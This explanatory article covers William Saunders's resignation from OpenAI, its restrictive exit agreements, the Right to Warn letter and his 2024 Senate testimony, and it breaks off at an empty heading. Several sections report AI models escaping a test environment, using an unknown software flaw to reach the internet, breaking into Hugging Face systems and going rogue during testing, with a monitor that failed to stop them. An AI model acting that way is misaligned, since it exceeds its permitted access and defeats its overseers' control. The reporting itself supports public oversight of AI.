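# William Saunders's departure from OpenAI and his 2024 Senate testimony

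## Saunders's work at OpenAI, his resignation and the agreement he was asked to sign

William Saunders is a computer scientist who spent three years at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, working on how to keep AI systems under human control. He resigned on 15 February 2024. Later that year he said publicly that OpenAI's leaders were running the company more like the Titanic than the Apollo program, and on 17 September he testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He explained his reasons in some detail, even though OpenAI's contract for departing staff had made it very expensive to do so.

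OpenAI's stated aim is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what people intend. People overseeing a system can check its work while it is weaker than they are, for example by comparing a summary with the original or running the code. It is much less clear what to do once the system is better at the task than they are.

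In 2023 OpenAI formed the Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than their supervisors. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior alignment researcher, led the team. Saunders had joined OpenAI's alignment group in 2021 and moved with the group into the new team. In his August 2024 essay *Principles for the AGI Race*, he wrote that nobody yet knew how to solve the problem, and that a number of people around him guessed such systems might arrive within a few years.

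### What he worked on

Saunders was a software engineer and machine learning researcher at Google and Ought before he joined OpenAI, according to *William Saunders*, a staff page from METR, the AI testing organisation that he later joined and has since left. His first project at OpenAI was model-written criticism, which might help people find faults in a model's answers. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) gave paid workers a long passage, a question about it and a summary that answered the question, and told them to list every fault they could find in the summary. Workers who also saw eight criticisms written by a language model found about 50% more faults than those who worked alone.

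That number could be misleading because workers might have accepted whatever the model suggested. So the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Readers with the model's help found the flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without it. The model did help, but readers using it still missed more than half of the flaws. The summary's writer judged about the same share of criticisms valid in both cases (71% with help, 73% without).

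In the same paper, the researchers found that models were better at detecting that an answer had a flaw than at describing the flaw to a human reader. They found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. A model's written criticism could therefore leave out problems that the model was able to detect.

One response is to look inside the model instead of relying on what it writes, as interpretability research does. A language model contains many small units called neurons, each of which responds strongly to some pieces of text and weakly to others. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, a large OpenAI model, write a short explanation of what set off each neuron in GPT-2, a much older and smaller one. Saunders, who led the project with Jeff Wu, came up with the first version of the method for scoring these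 explanations. GPT-4 gets the explanation and a piece of text, and predicts how strongly the neuron will respond at each point. The closer the predictions are to the neuron's real responses, the higher the score.

Just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, or about one in three hundred, got an explanation that scored 0.8 or better. OpenAI acknowledged in a post of the same title that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, that the technique worked badly on larger models, and that it was a long way from being able to detect something like dishonesty.

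OpenAI then promoted Saunders to manage a team of four, which tried to understand the parts of a model in context instead of one at a time. The work led to *Transformer Debugger*, a tool for investigating why a model produced one word and not another. It identifies the components that contributed to the choice, shows automatically written explanations of what activates them, and traces the connections between them. A researcher can also intervene in the model's computation and see how the output changes. The developers built it for small language models and demonstrated it on the smallest version of GPT-2.

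All this put Saunders in a good position to judge how much OpenAI's researchers could see inside a model and how reliably human checkers could catch its mistakes. It gave him no inside view of the board, and he writes about events there as an employee outside it.

### The Preparedness Framework and the board crisis

Saunders says his unease began with what he calls warning signs in the leadership's decisions about OpenAI's current models. He proposed ideas to the people in power and felt that they ignored him. He gives no examples, so these early complaints are hard to assess. He is much more specific about the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating the dangerous capabilities of its models and tying release decisions to the ratings.

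The framework covered cyberattacks, persuasion, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and AI systems acting autonomously outside anyone's control. Its ratings were Low, Medium, High and Critical. A model would count as Critical if, for instance, it could find and exploit weaknesses in all software, or carry out AI research entirely by itself and so set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. Saunders thought much of this was useful, but he was disturbed that the first draft did not say whether OpenAI would release a system it knew to be Critical.

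During the discussion a senior executive asked, in Saunders's paraphrase, whether he couldn't imagine a situation in which he would want to deploy a Critical-risk system. Saunders took the executive to be suggesting that OpenAI should be able to put the world at risk if it thought that was right. The executive may have been testing the rule against a hard case, as people who draft rules do. Saunders gives only the gist of the question and doesn't name the executive or report the rest of the conversation. On either reading, someone inside the company would have decided whether the risk was worth taking, and that was what bothered Saunders.

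He and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit not to release High or Critical systems unless it could first reduce the risk. They succeeded, and he gives the company credit for it. But the decision about whether safeguards had reduced the risk enough stayed mainly with the chief executive, Sam Altman. A Safety Advisory Group would advise him, and he could overrule it. It was unclear what part, if any, outsiders would play. Saunders also saw the company making increasingly ambitious plans to advance the technology without seriously trying to avoid a race. He later softened this criticism in a note added to the essay. He gave OpenAI partial credit for one unsuccessful attempt at an alternative, and mentioned its old promise to stop competing and assist a rival that got close to AGI first, which he thought mostly unrealistic.

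The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and in November 2023 it did, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever and Helen Toner, a director who would later testify alongside Saunders, played key roles. Employees protested, Altman arranged to take most of them with him to Microsoft, and within days he was chief executive again and much of the board had resigned. Fortune (2024) reported that safety remained a point of contention inside the company after his return, and Sutskever seemed to disappear from view.

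Saunders writes that he lost trust in both the former board's ability to govern and the good faith of OpenAI's leadership. He resigned about three months later.

His team lasted another three months. In mid-May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, Leike publicly criticized the company's priorities, and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team into its wider research effort. John Schulman, a co-founder, took over Leike's role, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*. People disputed whether OpenAI had deprived the team of resources, and Saunders later raised the issue with the Senate. He writes that by August many or all of the people who had spoken up against releasing Critical-risk systems had also left.

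### How the exit agreement worked

Saunders had planned to leave quietly, mostly to avoid causing trouble for colleagues who still thought it was worth staying, but he changed his mind because of the exit paperwork.

OpenAI paid a large part of its employees' compensation in units of a holding company, which gave them a claim on future profits. Employees earned these units over time, a process called vesting. Since OpenAI was a private company, staff could normally sell their units only when it organised a sale. A sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion, so a departing researcher could easily have had millions of dollars in units but little of it in cash.

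The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) issued to a departing employee later leaked. According to the covering letter in a redacted copy, the employee had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep any vested units. The first paragraph of the enclosed release listed those units as what the employee would get for signing. Companies often offer departing employees extra pay in return for their silence, but OpenAI offered people units they had already earned.

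In return the employee gave up any legal claims against the company, including whistleblowing claims, and accepted a set of lasting restrictions:

- No disparaging statements about OpenAI to any third party "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause has no end date and no exception for criticism that is true.
- Secrecy about the agreement itself, "now and forever", with exceptions for a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. Someone who had signed could not tell the public why they had gone silent.
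- If OpenAI established a breach, it could take back the equity and recover its legal costs. Disputes would go to a private arbitrator in San Francisco instead of a court.

So the vested units did two jobs. The fear of losing them got the signature, and afterwards the same fear kept the signer quiet.

The agreement still allowed signers to give information to a state or federal agency as part of a claim, hearing or investigation. One of Saunders's harshest charges is that OpenAI could have fired a dissenting member of the Safety Advisory Group and then coerced that person into an agreement never to discuss the matter with the public or the government. The contract supports what he says about the public, but he overstates the restriction on talking to the government, at least where agencies are concerned. However, the exceptions name agencies and courts but not Congress, and a person with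 millions of dollars at stake might not want to test what they allowed.

Saunders writes that he and others "received" these agreements on leaving, but he does not say in the essay whether he signed. Before the terms became public, he had posted a short note online that listed his projects and resignation date but gave no reason for leaving. A reader promptly asked whether he was under a non-disclosure agreement.

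### How it came out, and what OpenAI withdrew

When Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, people wanted to know why former staff said so little about their departures. On 17 May Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox, who had seen the contract, reported that it was the reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit over similar worries, had refused to sign it. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Piper's two stories and Altman's response of 18 May. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that he had not known about it and should have.

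Piper's second story, a few days later, made that harder to accept. In two cases OpenAI had given people seven days to sign. When one former employee declined and found a lawyer, the company changed its threat and told him he could be excluded from future sales, which would leave him unable to sell his units. Altman had signed the holding company's April 2023 documents, which gave OpenAI wide powers over former employees' equity. Gizmodo took the leak to suggest that Altman knew about the clause, but his signature shows only that he approved the documents, not that he had read the clause. The company certainly knew about it before the press reported it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

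On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees to say that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the company also dropped the non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork and released former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Kwon apologised for the distress.

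OpenAI repeatedly said it had never taken anyone's equity. That may well be true, but it is not much of a defence, since a threat to take equity can work without being carried out. The May announcement did not guarantee critics a place in future sales, though the company said it expected former employees to remain eligible. It also did not lift the duty to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret.

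OpenAI's retreat came too late for Saunders. The agreements, he writes, "broke my trust completely". He could not imagine a company that could be trusted with AGI writing such contracts, hiding them from current staff, refusing to negotiate and playing the matter down once the story started to come out. His complaint had been about accountability from the start. The chief executive could overrule his safety advisers, and the board had tried to remove him and failed. Accountability therefore depended on insiders who were willing to talk, and OpenAI had been making them choose between talking and keeping their savings. One could object that a harsh contract reveals very little about a company's safety work. Non-disclosure terms are standard at many technology companies, as Bloomberg noted, although tying a ban on criticism to employees' shares upset some of OpenAI's own staff.

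### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Saunders and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had ties to Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

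The signatories reason from who knows what. AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders don't, and they have only weak obligations to share it with governments and none to share it with civil society. Until effective government oversight exists, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Ordinary whistleblower protection does not help them much, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks in question are not yet regulated. They therefore ask AI companies to commit to four principles:

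1. No agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and no retaliation against critics through their vested pay.
2. A verifiably anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns with the public so long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

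OpenAI had conceded most of the first principle twelve days earlier. The fourth is a much larger demand, because it would excuse a breach of confidentiality. The signatories accept that people should never release confidential information unnecessarily, and that they should try a proper anonymous channel first once one exists. Until then, they say, employees should remain free to go to the public.

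The same day, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the group was accusing the company of recklessness without offering many details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence, since it described no incident that would change the mind of a reader who doubted the charge. It is weaker as a criticism of the signatories, who were now free to disparage OpenAI but still not to disclose its secrets. The exit agreement defined proprietary information broadly enough to include policies, staffing, practices and even "philosophies", so former employees could say that they were alarmed but risked a lawsuit if they said exactly why. There may also have been no single damning fact to reveal, only a series of decisions that looked worse from the inside. Saunders's essay, two months later, fits that second explanation fairly well. It gave more detail about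 the argument over the draft framework and the executive's question, but he named no executive and published no internal document.

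## The comparison with Apollo and the Titanic, and the case for leaving

On 3 July 2024, a month after the Right to Warn letter, Saunders explained his resignation on the technology journalist Alex Kantrowitz's podcast. He said that while he was at OpenAI, he would sometimes ask himself whether the company was on a path more like the Apollo program or more like the Titanic. Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth* quotes him as saying, "I really didn't want to end up working for the Titanic of AI." In a longer extract in Windows Central's *A former OpenAI employee left after claiming it felt like the 'Titanic'*, he said he was most unsettled that OpenAI was on course to change the world, and yet when it released things "their priorities are more like a product company".

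People called the Titanic unsinkable, Saunders said, but it had too few lifeboats. The Apollo program had enough redundancy to bring the crew of Apollo 13 home after a serious failure in space. According to Windows Central, the AI disasters he had in mind were large-scale cyberattacks and biological weapons, and one of his "lifeboats" was to delay new models so researchers had time to look for dangers. Because a delay is meant to prevent a disaster, it resembles slowing down among icebergs more than carrying lifeboats for use after a collision. The Titanic's captain failed to slow down despite several warnings.

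Set out as an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. Building AGI can fail catastrophically.
2. What separates good management from bad is the provision people make before a failure.
3. At OpenAI, that provision came second to products.
4. So OpenAI resembled the White Star Line, which owned the Titanic, more than it resembled NASA.

OpenAI's leaders accept that the work could end in catastrophe. Joe Benton (2026) points out in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Tangermann objected that AGI was still entirely theoretical and that the technology might not lead anywhere, but that objection has become much weaker since 2024.

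The claim about products is harder to check from outside. Jan Leike, who led Saunders's old team, said when he resigned that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2025) reported. This supports Saunders, but the two men worked in the same part of the company and probably saw many of the same decisions. Neither remark identifies a product that OpenAI released despite a known danger. Saunders made a more specific complaint to the Senate about release dates.

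### The lifeboats and the fire

The Titanic had lifeboat places for 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, and some 1,500 died. The White Star Line had provided twenty boats, though the law required only sixteen, with room for roughly 960 people. British rules set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage, but officials had not updated the scale as ships grew, so it stopped at 10,000 tons, while the Titanic measured over 46,000.

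This supports updating the rules more than it supports singling out the company. Other large liners also had too few lifeboats, and in 1914 governments agreed on a convention that required places for everyone. That doesn't excuse the White Star Line, which knew how many tickets it was selling and could have fitted more boats. But if the lesson is about rules, Saunders's comparison works better as an argument for regulation than as an accusation against OpenAI's managers. He would probably not object, since he wrote in his August 2024 essay that he knew of no law that would stop a company from releasing an AI system it had itself rated Critical. OpenAI had no official standard, not even an outdated one, so it wrote its own.

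The crew lowered many of the Titanic's lifeboats partly empty, leaving hundreds of places unused, and only about 700 people survived. A safety policy can fail in the same way if the people applying it have never practised or are too rushed.

Apollo is a weaker model than Saunders suggests. President Kennedy had set a deadline of the end of the 1960s, and NASA was racing the Soviet Union. In January 1967, a fire during a ground test killed the astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee. NASA had filled the cabin with pure oxygen under pressure and left a lot of flammable material inside. The hatch opened inward, and the crew could not get it open in time. NASA had failed to provide for dangers that its engineers could have foreseen.

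When an oxygen tank burst on Apollo 13 in 1970, the crew survived by using the lunar module, their landing craft, as a lifeboat. NASA had sent Apollo 8 around the Moon in December 1968 without a lunar module, partly out of concern that the Soviets would get there first. The same accident on that flight would have killed the crew.

So advance preparation does not distinguish the two cases as clearly as the argument requires. NASA did respond well to the fire, flying no astronauts for more than twenty months while it rebuilt the hatch and the cabin. It could learn this way because the fire killed three people and left everyone else able to investigate, whereas Saunders is worried about failures that nobody would be able to investigate.

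When Business Insider raised Apollo's safety problems, Saunders replied that no new technology is free of risk and that he wanted OpenAI to take "all possible reasonable steps", Tangermann reports. This is a sensible retreat, and it shifts the dispute to what counts as reasonable and who decides.

### Iterative deployment and David Robinson's reply

OpenAI could say it already works as NASA did. It calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, fixing what goes wrong, and then releasing a somewhat more capable one. No laboratory test covers everything that millions of users will try. If the steps are small, faults should appear while the damage is still limited, and the public has time to adjust. A company that worked in secret for years and then released something far more powerful would face all its problems at once. Apollo also advanced in steps, with test flights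 in Earth orbit and a full rehearsal near the Moon before anyone landed.

Trial and error works as long as failures stay small, are noticed quickly and teach developers something about the next system. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in autumn 2026, thinks they no longer stay small. He spent three and a half years there, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for twelve major launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Explaining his resignation in The Atlantic, he wrote that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026), and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

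Robinson's stronger point against iterative deployment is about the size of the failures, since a defender can grant that failures will happen and that the method depends on learning from them. In his main example, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Benton puts the number of agents in the hundreds. OpenAI then tightened its safeguards, but they soon failed again. A monitor raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before someone stopped the training run by hand, according to a Chinese account of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026).

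Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) notes that Robinson was also writing about systems that went rogue during testing. Releasing models to the public in careful steps does not prevent a model from causing harm before its release.

Saunders wants AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow planning, so that one human mistake cannot lead to disaster. He wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience in making aircraft fly safely or preventing reactor meltdowns. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

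Those people know part of what is needed. A reactor engineer would not have left an alarm unconnected to a shutdown. But aviation and nuclear engineers learned a great deal from accidents in their own fields, and they can calculate how a wing or a reactor will behave. Nobody can do this for a large AI model. Robinson seems to recognise the difference, since he also wants a new science of making models choose safely when nobody is watching, developed before companies build markedly stronger systems.

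OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. He listed improvements to the security of test environments, to monitoring and to work with outside evaluators. Much of that list fits Robinson's description of guardrails being improved after something has gone wrong. The claim about holding models back has better support. Constantin reports that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that had failed the company's safety tests. This was a real sacrifice, though OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself.

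### How much evidence a release needs

Saunders's essay, *Principles for the AGI Race*, is more useful than the Titanic here because it tries to say what a company should know before it takes a serious risk. Saunders ranks the possible evidence from best to worst:

1. A mathematical proof that the danger is impossible, which he thinks nobody can produce for AI.
2. A theory good enough to calculate the risk precisely, as in nuclear physics. He thinks this is probably out of reach too.
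3. A safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the system cannot behave dangerously, which scientists broadly accept and tests support.
4. Extensive tests that try to bring out dangerous abilities and fail.
5. Tests that do bring them out, followed by a repair based on understanding the cause, which prevents all similar problems.
6. Tests that bring them out, followed by a patch that stops only the behaviour the testers saw.
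7. An argument for safety in which independent reviewers find serious holes.
8. An argument that no independent reviewer has examined.
9. "Vibes", where people have used the system a little and guess that it is fine.

Iterative deployment can lead developers to fix the underlying cause of a fault or merely patch it, and Saunders considers the difference crucial. He calls patching unacceptably dangerous where a catastrophe is possible, because developers who don't understand a fault can't know how many similar ones remain. His fourth level looks too high, though, because tests that find no problems are reassuring only if they would have detected existing ones, and Robinson doubts that current tests can identify a model's real intentions.

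Saunders also offers some tentative numbers, based partly on the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he writes that a 1 in 1,000 chance of this would probably have been too high. When a decision puts other people at risk, he argues, benefits 1.1 times as large as the downsides are not enough. Benefits ten times as large might be, if the people making the estimates are confident that they aren't off by a factor of ten.

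In a hypothetical case, a company can release a model now or spend six more months on safety. Its staff estimate that releasing now would save 20,000 lives through faster medical research, but would also carry a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone uses the early release to start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 10 million divided by 10,000, or 1,000 lives. The expected benefit is twenty times that, so releasing now seems to pass a cost-benefit test.

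But suppose that in tests the model gave real help with a biological weapon, and the company reached the 1 in 10,000 figure by blocking only those particular requests. The true chance could easily be 1 in 1,000. The expected loss would then be 10,000 lives, the benefits would be only twice as large, and the company should wait. Saunders would also want independent reviewers to check the calculations, and people with no money or power at stake to take part in the decision.

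If the danger were human extinction, even the original odds would be far too high. A 1 in 10,000 chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800,000 lives, forty times the benefit. So a company can't treat every risk below 1 in 1,000 as acceptable.

If the staff's first estimate was right, waiting under this rule lets 20,000 people die to avoid an expected 1,000 deaths. Saunders accepts this kind of trade because he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from waiting when a failure may be unrecoverable. Someone who gives more weight to the people who die during a delay could reasonably set a lower ratio.

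One reader of the essay disputed Saunders's history, writing that the calculations about the atmosphere were good but did not settle the matter beyond reasonable doubt, and that the physicist Enrico Fermi and others kept rechecking them until the day of the test. Saunders says he could have accepted the test given overwhelming evidence. If the reader is right, he might have had to oppose it under his own rule.

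The executives in the invented case might add that a less careful rival will release something similar in three months anyway. Saunders calls this racing, by which he means doing something that would otherwise be bad for other people on the grounds that it helps you win and that your victory is better for the world than your rival's. A company can be racing even if nothing it does makes the rival go faster. Saunders doesn't rule out racing, but he wants racers to write down in advance when they would stop, check how close their rivals are, ask how much worse a rival's victory would be, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation.

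The realistic way out that Saunders sees for an AI company is to stop making models more capable and work on products and reliability instead. This is a little surprising, because he had complained that OpenAI behaved like a product company. His objection, then, must have been to treating each more powerful system as just another product, rather than to products themselves.

### Whether to leave

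The essay opens with another analogy, the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Saunders imagines himself as a physicist who joins to stop Hitler from getting the bomb first, and who later watches the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki knowing that he had a part in it. Better preparation could have saved many of the people who died in the Titanic accident, but the Manhattan Project succeeded, so better management would not have helped the physicist. He would have needed to notice that his reason for joining no longer held.

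He hopes he would have acted like Joseph Rotblat, who resigned once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb, or like the signatories of Leo Szilárd's petition, which asked President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb. Neither course changed what happened, since the project went on without Rotblat and the petition never reached Truman. The history gives a scientist good reasons to refuse to take part, but it does not show whether leaving works better than protesting from inside.

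Saunders nevertheless favors leaving. His last principle is to notice when you can no longer uphold the others. The warning signs include having information kept from you, being isolated from power, and seeing leaders make bad decisions that nobody corrects. He writes that it is difficult to know what to do then, but that "the safest default option is to just leave".

Leaving is safe in a narrow sense, because people who leave stop contributing to something they believe is dangerous. Whether it makes the world safer depends on who makes the decisions after they have gone. Saunders himself says a good principle is one that would work well if others in the same situation adopted it. But if everyone who distrusts a company's leaders resigns, the people who trust them will run it.

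Saunders and several colleagues won the commitment on High and Critical systems by speaking up inside OpenAI. Many or all of them later left, and the head of the Preparedness team lost that post in circumstances Saunders calls unclear. The written commitment remained, but the company had fewer people likely to object if its leaders interpreted it loosely. However, most of those who had won the commitment evidently did not consider that a good enough reason to stay.

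Robinson's experience is a better test of staying, because he stayed for more than two years after Saunders resigned and helped shape the policy itself. "Perhaps I should have stayed and fought," he wrote, but he and his colleagues were so busy "sprinting" that they seldom had time even to consider big changes. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the company. This evidence calls for a little caution, since people who think they are doing some good inside a company rarely publish essays about it.

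Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist on the Superalignment team, briefly explained why he was staying. When the team broke up in May 2024, his two-year leave at OpenAI was nearly over. He wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that he had decided to spend his last months doing his best for AI safety, such as by getting watermarking, a hidden signal that marks text as AI-written, closer to deployment. He gave up little by staying a few more months, and only someone inside the company could carry out such a project.

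Benton describes a harder version of the choice. Many safety researchers he knows believe that less conscientious people will replace them if they stop, and that they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton left Anthropic for METR. His former manager Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, was still at Anthropic.

On 8 October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, who had endorsed the Right to Warn letter, told safety-minded staff to leave. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an open letter to researchers, he concedes that there are real reasons to stay, above all insiders' information and resources. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also describes his own motivated reasoning, saying that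 for years he played down the risks of his research because he wanted to keep doing it.

The last point gives people inside a good reason to distrust their own arguments for staying, but it does not show that those arguments are wrong. Bengio also has an interest in whether they leave. He runs LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design, and he writes that it and similar groups lack "people like you". This makes his appeal more practical, because he is offering them somewhere to go.

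Bengio goes further than Saunders in two ways. He writes that no risk of catastrophe is acceptable, while Saunders would allow some risk for a large enough benefit. Bengio also addresses staff at all the leading companies, whatever they think of their managers. Saunders asks people to decide for themselves how they would face a high-risk decision, and to consider the alternatives before joining an AI company. For his next job, he planned to help governments or civil society build the expertise to judge such decisions.

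## What Saunders told the Senate about OpenAI, and how the claims have held up

On 17 September 2024 Saunders testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, chaired by Senator Richard Blumenthal. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists the other witnesses as Helen Toner; Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

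Saunders described some things he had seen at OpenAI, drew conclusions about others and made two forecasts, but he seldom said which was which. The difference matters because outsiders can check his conclusions against public documents but must mostly rely on his word for much of what he saw.

### Access to GPT-4

*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) states that for long periods OpenAI had vulnerabilities that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass access controls and steal its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This is probably the most serious of his first-hand observations. Anyone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without the company's safeguards if they had enough computers. Saunders did not claim that anyone had taken the weights. He gave no dates and did not describe the vulnerabilities, so nobody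 outside OpenAI can check the claim directly.

When Blumenthal asked whether companies rewarded safety work, Saunders said that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity". According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) of the hearing, he said the company was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they made extra work for researchers or slowed them down. Saunders was in a good position to know the goal, but he was inferring that it explained the weak security. The inference is plausible, since access controls usually take researchers some time.

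Outside reporting gives some support to the broader complaint. Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of its technology from an employee forum, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report reprinted by The Star. In April of that year, executives told staff about the breach but not the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer information and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

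The hacker came from outside and did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, whereas Saunders described a weakness that could have let insiders take the models themselves. Leopold Aschenbrenner's case is closer to what Saunders described. He worked on safety at OpenAI, and after the breach he sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him. He called the dismissal politically motivated, and the company said his security concerns had not led to it.

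OpenAI's head of security, Matt Knight, told the Times that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT. OpenAI had also appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to its board and to a new safety and security committee. These answers came two months before the hearing, so they do not address what Saunders said about GPT-4.

By 2026, OpenAI was also having trouble containing its models. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026). The two models escaped from a locked-down test environment and used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. In Rep. Casar's office's *Oversight letter to OpenAI* (2026), members of Congress raised the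 possibility that this had gone on for days without detection, and asked when OpenAI first found out. A model escaping is different from an engineer stealing one, but both depend on whether a company controls access to its systems and notices when the controls fail. On that general point, Saunders looks more credible than he did in 2024, though his specific claim about GPT-4 still rests on his testimony.

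### Release dates and safety tests

Saunders also testified, again from what he had seen, that OpenAI would tell customers it was going to ship a product by a certain date before deciding how much safety work to do, and that office politics affected the decision. He concluded that OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor" and might miss dangerous capabilities in future systems.

He named no product. The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, three months after he left. Three people familiar with the testing told The Washington Post that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol to meet a launch date that OpenAI's leaders had chosen. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun, and the testers completed their evaluations in one week. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said.

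OpenAI had prepared more carefully than the party suggests. A member of its preparedness team told the Post that he had seen the problem coming and had agreed with executives in April that, if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version it had already tested. The team also did practice runs and had human evaluators standing by in several cities. The team member said that a week was enough to complete the tests, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the team had told itself not to do it again. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process".

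Both accounts could be true, because testers can finish every planned test and still have no time to look into an odd result. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

Testing time was also short for o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI announced five days before the hearing. According to OpenAI's safety report, the *o1 System Card*, the outside testers at METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August and a later one on 3 September, and stopped testing on 9 September. METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do. OpenAI's own hacking tests used a near-final version, which solved 26.7% of the high-school-level challenges. The final version solved 43.0%. OpenAI published both numbers and still rated the hacking risk Low, but a developer that tests one version and releases a stronger one could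 miss a dangerous capability in the way Saunders feared.

Toner gave the senators an older example, involving a joint Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to approve uses of OpenAI's models. Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without the board's approval. By Toner's account, Microsoft broke the rule, so the incident is weak evidence about OpenAI's promises to its own customers, but better evidence that a safety process can be bypassed when a big launch is coming. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the India release among the red flags that led OpenAI's board to fire Altman in 2023. Toner also mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before a Google event, but she had left the board by then and was passing on concerns from inside the company.

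Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She described growing doubts about whether the non-profit board was meaningfully overseeing the business, Piedmont Exedra reported. Musk lost, KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. He had accused Altman of turning a non-profit into a moneymaking company behind his back, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI tested its models properly.

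Altman had assured the subcommittee in 2023 that OpenAI tests every new system extensively and brings in outside experts before releasing it. Senator Josh Hawley read this assurance to Toner and asked whether it was accurate. She said that it was possible to describe the company's activities that way, but that the question was how much testing was enough, who decided, and what incentives they had. Much of the dispute between Saunders and OpenAI is about the same question, since OpenAI can list the tests it ran and Saunders can reply that the launch date determined how long they lasted.

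### The promised computing power

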